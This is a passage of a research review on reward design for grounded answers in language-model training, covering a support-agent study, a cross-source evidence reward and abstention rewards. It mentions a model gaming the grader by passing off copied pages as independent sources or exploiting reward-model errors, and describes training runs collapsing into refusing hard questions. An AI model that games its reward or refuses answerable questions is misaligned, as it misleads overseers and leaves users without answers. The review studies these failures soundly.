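Developers can also check training material before rewarding a model for repeating it. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tried this with a customer-support agent for a company's referral programme. They had past replies from human operators, but some relied on customer records that the agent couldn't open.

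A language model compared 8,680 factual claims in the replies with the company's documents and the records available to the agent. It found full support for 74.8% of them. The researchers then rewarded the agent with

F = 2pc / (p + c)

where p is the share of the agent's claims that its own retrieved evidence supports, and c is the share of the operator's claims that the agent's answer includes. In one version, c counted all the operator's claims. In the other, it counted only the verified ones. The second version cut the share of answers flagged for hallucination from 39.1% to 32.5%, while the agent answered the same share of requests. However, the share of responses that met the customer's need fell from 72.6% to 68.3%.

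Some of this trade-off follows from the design, because the first version rewards the agent for repeating facts it can't verify, and the test flags unsupported facts. About half of the unverified claims involved missing or incomplete customer data, and a manual review suggested that operators were wrong in at most about 5% of the inspected cases. The filter therefore mostly removed claims the agent had no way to check, many of them probably true, which may be why the filtered version met fewer customers' needs.

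The researchers later put more weight on supported claims and penalized the agent for breaking service rules or missing the customer's need. The final agent had a hallucination rate of 8.6% and met the customer's need 71.5% of the time. In a live test, it closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the segments they checked.

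This design protects the agent from an operator's mistake unless the company's records contain the same mistake. If a company document gives an outdated bonus, the reward will train the agent to repeat it. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that their checks show whether the available sources support a claim, not whether those sources are correct. That risk is easier to manage in a company than on the web because a company can correct its own documents.

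### Requiring independent sources

A rule requiring two sources can fail when sources copy from one another. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, built a reward that checks for this. They first examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33.2%), the cited pages didn't provide independent support.

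Their reward puts an answer through a series of tests and stops at the first failure. The later the failure, the higher the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward alone, and kept the search results fixed so that only its use of the evidence could change. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded answers to 512 questions:

| First test the answer failed | Reward | Answers before training | Answers after training |
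|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a relevant source | 0 | 186 | 20 |
| Cites at least two supporting sources | 0.17 | 42 | 4 |
| Sources trace back to different originals | 0.33 | 123 | 172 |
| Notices any conflict between sources | 0.50 | 63 | 110 |
| Sums up agreement fairly, or says which source takes which side | 0.67 | 53 | 123 |
| Weighs conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency | 0.83 | 20 | 33 |
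| None | 1 | 25 | 50 |

The biggest change was that the model started citing relevant sources. Its use of independent sources improved less. Of the answers that reached the independence test, 57% passed before training and 65% after. For some questions, every supporting page came from the same original source, so no honest answer could have passed the test.

A model can also get a higher reward on such questions by presenting copies as separate sources if the grader doesn't notice, a risk that Zhao and colleagues recognize. The small model that gave the rewards labeled 83.9% of their benchmark examples correctly, so there were some errors the policy could exploit during training.

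This study did test an independence requirement in training, but it measured how well answers used evidence, not whether they were true. It also combined the independence requirement with several other tests, so it doesn't show what a two-source rule would achieve alone.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

If good sources disagree and the checker can't tell which is right, a model could earn credit for declining to choose. Several teams have trained models to abstain, but mostly for other reasons.

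The reward in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) depends on the difficulty of the question. If p is the model's adjusted chance of answering correctly, abstaining earns 1 − p before any penalties, so answering earns a higher reward on average when p is above one half. A further penalty applies if the model's behaviour starts to collapse during training. The conflict in *ERA* (2026) is between the retrieved text and what the model already believes. *ERA* gives such examples more weight when retrieval seems certain, which usually pushes the model towards the text. This helps when the model is wrong, but a confidently worded false page could also push the model towards its claims.

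Rewards for abstaining are easy to set too high. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Ignoring the reward's other terms, a model with probability p of being right expects 3p − 1 points from answering, so it should abstain unless p is above two-thirds. A small model will rarely be that sure of its answers to hard questions. Runs that used the published learning rate, or skipped a preliminary training stage, collapsed into refusals.

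Rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it to refuse hard questions every time, which *KARL* (2026) calls the "abstention trap". Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question, six of them wrong and two of them "I don't know". If abstaining gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, the two refusals score above the average for the eight answers, so training makes refusals more likely. Once all eight answers are refusals, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing more from the question. KARL therefore has the model explore which questions it can answer before adjusting how often it abstains.

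Refusing to answer is usually too crude for long answers. The abstention baselines in *Only Say What You Know* cut Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 30.2, because a refusal contains no supported claims. It makes more sense to leave out a disputed detail, such as a year, and keep the rest of the answer, or to say that the sources disagree. Mishra and colleagues used written examples instead of a reward to teach models when to refuse, and found that prompting alone didn't produce reliable decisions about whether to answer.

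Of these designs, Binary RAR comes closest to rewarding a model for abstaining when sources conflict. When the checker has both the museum's page and the newspaper, an answer giving either year earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 1. But a full explanation of the disagreement might also earn 0, because it repeats a year that one of the sources contradicts. The checker's instructions don't cover that case, and Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't report results for questions with conflicting sources.

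### Filtering pages and asking people

The simplest measure is to filter sources before calculating any reward. None of these studies trained the same model with filtered and unfiltered pages, so the effect of filtering on training remains untested. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their documents as reliable, but collected them through an ordinary Google search. FARCA's Wikipedia extracts and the support agent's company documents are much narrower collections, but neither study compared its collection with the open web.

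A filter that admits too few sources can make a reward penalize true claims. Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against web search results, then against the person's Wikipedia article. The article supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. For methods that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, and the methods' ranking changed. A reward based only on the article would penalize every claim that lost support. Some of those claims may have been errors that the web results had supported, but many were probably true details that the article left out.

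The customer-support study partly tested human review in training. Professional assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned the recurring mistakes into automatic checks. With penalties based on these checks and on missed customer needs, the hallucination rate fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of responses that met the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. However, the assessors were looking for bad advice and did not settle disputes between sources.

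Editors in the same study reviewed groups of operator claims that lacked full support, then corrected the company's documents where necessary. In one case they added a missing rule that a status update can take 96 hours. Their review was essential because only about two-thirds of the gaps that the automated checker flagged in a test were real. But the researchers didn't compare an agent trained on the old documents with one trained on the corrected ones, so we don't know how much, if at all, the corrections help training.

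A developer with limited time for human review could start with claims for which the checker finds both supporting and contradicting pages, and withhold the reward until a reviewer decides. This would catch the error in the museum's opening year if the checker found both pages, but not if it found only the newspaper. Reviewers would therefore also need to check a random sample of the claims that passed without dispute.
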